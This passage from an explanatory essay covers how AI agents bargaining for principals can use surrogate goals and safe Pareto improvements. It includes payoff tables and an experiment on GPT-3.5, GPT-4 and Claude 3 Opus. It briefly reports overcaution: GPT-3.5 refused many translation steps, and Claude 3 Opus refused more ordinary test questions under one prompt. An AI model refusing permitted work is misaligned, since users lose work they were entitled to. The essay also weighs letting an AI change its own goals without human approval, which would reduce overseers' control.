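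In the supply negotiation, the parties would divide the gain as they would if both could threaten, but without the expense of acquiring that power or the risk of a deadlock. However, a seller that can cut off spare parts to a buyer with no threat of its own gets 65 outside the marketplace and only 55 inside it. That seller would join only if the marketplace offered other advantages, such as more customers.

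The marketplace would also struggle to detect commitments made outside it. A seller's finance director could sign a contract elsewhere and mention it to the buyer by phone. The rule also doesn't protect against criminals, who have no membership to lose.

### Making a threat harmless

A principal can also reduce the damage from other people's threats by giving its agent a surrogate goal. The agent then treats a harmless event as if it were as bad for the principal as the one someone might really threaten. *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, from the research organisation Center on Long-Term Risk, traces the idea to unpublished 2016 work by Caspar Oesterheld. Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

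A shopkeeper facing the stranger, for example, could have his agent mind the stranger burning 10 of the stranger's own money as much as it minds 30 of damage to the shop. The stranger could then threaten to burn the money instead of damaging the shop. This threat would be just as likely to work and would cost him the same to carry out. If the agent refused and he burned the money, the shop would be unharmed. In the earlier example with 1,000 shops, surrogate goals would reduce the shopkeepers' losses from 12,000 to 9,000, all of it payments to the stranger, and he would still make 8,000.

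A surrogate goal protects the threatened side without giving anyone the power to threaten, so even an agent that cannot make binding threats could have one. The threatener must believe that the agent has this goal, and needs a reason to threaten it instead of something the principal cares about. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less likely to give in to the harmful threat, although this could backfire if the threatener ignores the surrogate goal. The principal should also agree to the arrangement in advance, because the agent may give in to prevent something that would not have hurt the principal.

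Oesterheld and colleagues tested the idea with the 101 scenarios mentioned earlier. Besides the real threat and the threat to burn money, each scenario had a version with a pointless threat, such as to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The models tested included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The researchers normally ran each version 20 times and compared how often the model gave in. They tried four methods:

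- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples, taught GPT-3.5 to respond to both kinds of threat in the same way.
- A three-step procedure had the model detect a threat to burn money, translate it into the matching real threat, and respond to the translation in a fresh context that did not mention surrogate goals.
- A variant of this procedure used a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned for the translation.

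The simple prompt did far worse than the other methods, and fine-tuning did slightly better than the three-step procedure. However, GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that the three-step procedure produced results for only 55 of its 101 scenarios.

The researchers also checked whether the models now tried to prevent money from burning when nobody was making a threat. In 1,216 such scenarios, the three-step procedure changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points, and the simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 when the models could reason first and by more than 10 when they could not. The three-step procedure and fine-tuning hardly affected scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. With the simple prompt, Claude 3 Opus did much worse on these tests, mainly because it refused more questions.

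The experiment used old models and allowed them only to give in or refuse. In a real dispute, a company might respond to negative advertising with advertisements of its own, but the equivalent response to burning money is not obvious. The experiment also did not test whether threateners would switch to the harmless threat, and that switch is what protects the principal.

### Reducing the cost of a deadlock

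A surrogate goal is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how the parties bargain that makes all of them better off, however they would have bargained without it. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives another example, in which the parties agree that if their talks fail, they will accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) applies the idea to a version of Chicken. The two drivers agree to each write down a choice privately and to let the pair of choices determine what they do and who pays whom.

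| Choices | Payoffs without the agreement | Payoffs with it |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first goes straight | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second goes straight | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. The drivers therefore have the same incentives as before, and neither is worse off in any outcome. They don't have to agree on who would have swerved. The extra gains come from an option that gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing, which the second would never choose alone. The first driver then pays the second a share of the 8.

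If both write "straight", a random draw decides whether they crash or swerve, and they crash five times out of twelve. An agent with a blanket incapacity could not agree to this, because it would have to bind itself to a crash that hurts both sides. It could instead agree that both will swerve and each will destroy 5 units of its own money, which gives the same payoffs of −2 without hurting the other side. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also study agreements to destroy money. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) suggests that smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, could carry out commitments that depend on other parties' contracts.

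DiGiovanni warns that a party may demand more once failure would harm it less, so others will want proof that its demands have not risen. The parties may also prefer different improvements, which gives them something new to bargain over. A rule that an AI may never change its goals without human approval would also prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal when it cannot reach anyone. DiGiovanni proposes an exception for that case, but the developer would then have to trust the AI to recognise when the exception applies.

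### How the designs compare

The table shows how much of each use would remain under each design.

| Design | Walk-away positions | Penalty clauses | Enforcement of rights | Defensive deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket incapacity | Self-enforcing limits | Most | Lawsuits that pay | Blocking intruders |
| Closed list | Self-enforcing limits and listed prices | Listed types | Listed claims, even at a loss | Refusing ransoms, if listed |
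| Only the principal signs | All, but slower | All, but slower | All, but slower | All, but slower |
| Everyone who can trigger the response signs | Self-enforcing limits | Most | Lawsuits that pay, including those where the debtor agreed to cover costs | Blocking intruders |
| Cap and expiry date | Small losses, for a limited time | Up to the cap | Lawsuits with a loss below the cap | Cheap responses, with constant renewal |
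| Principal can veto at any time | Self-enforcing limits, firmer if the principal is slow to reach | Most, if the payer cannot stop the payment | Lawsuits that pay | Blocking intruders |
| Marketplace rule | Self-enforcing limits on both sides | Most | Lawsuits that pay | Blocking intruders; protection from members' threats |
| Surrogate goal | No added power | No added power | No added power | Less harm from threats that others carry out |
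| Freedom of a human representative | All lawful uses | All lawful uses | All lawful uses | All lawful uses |
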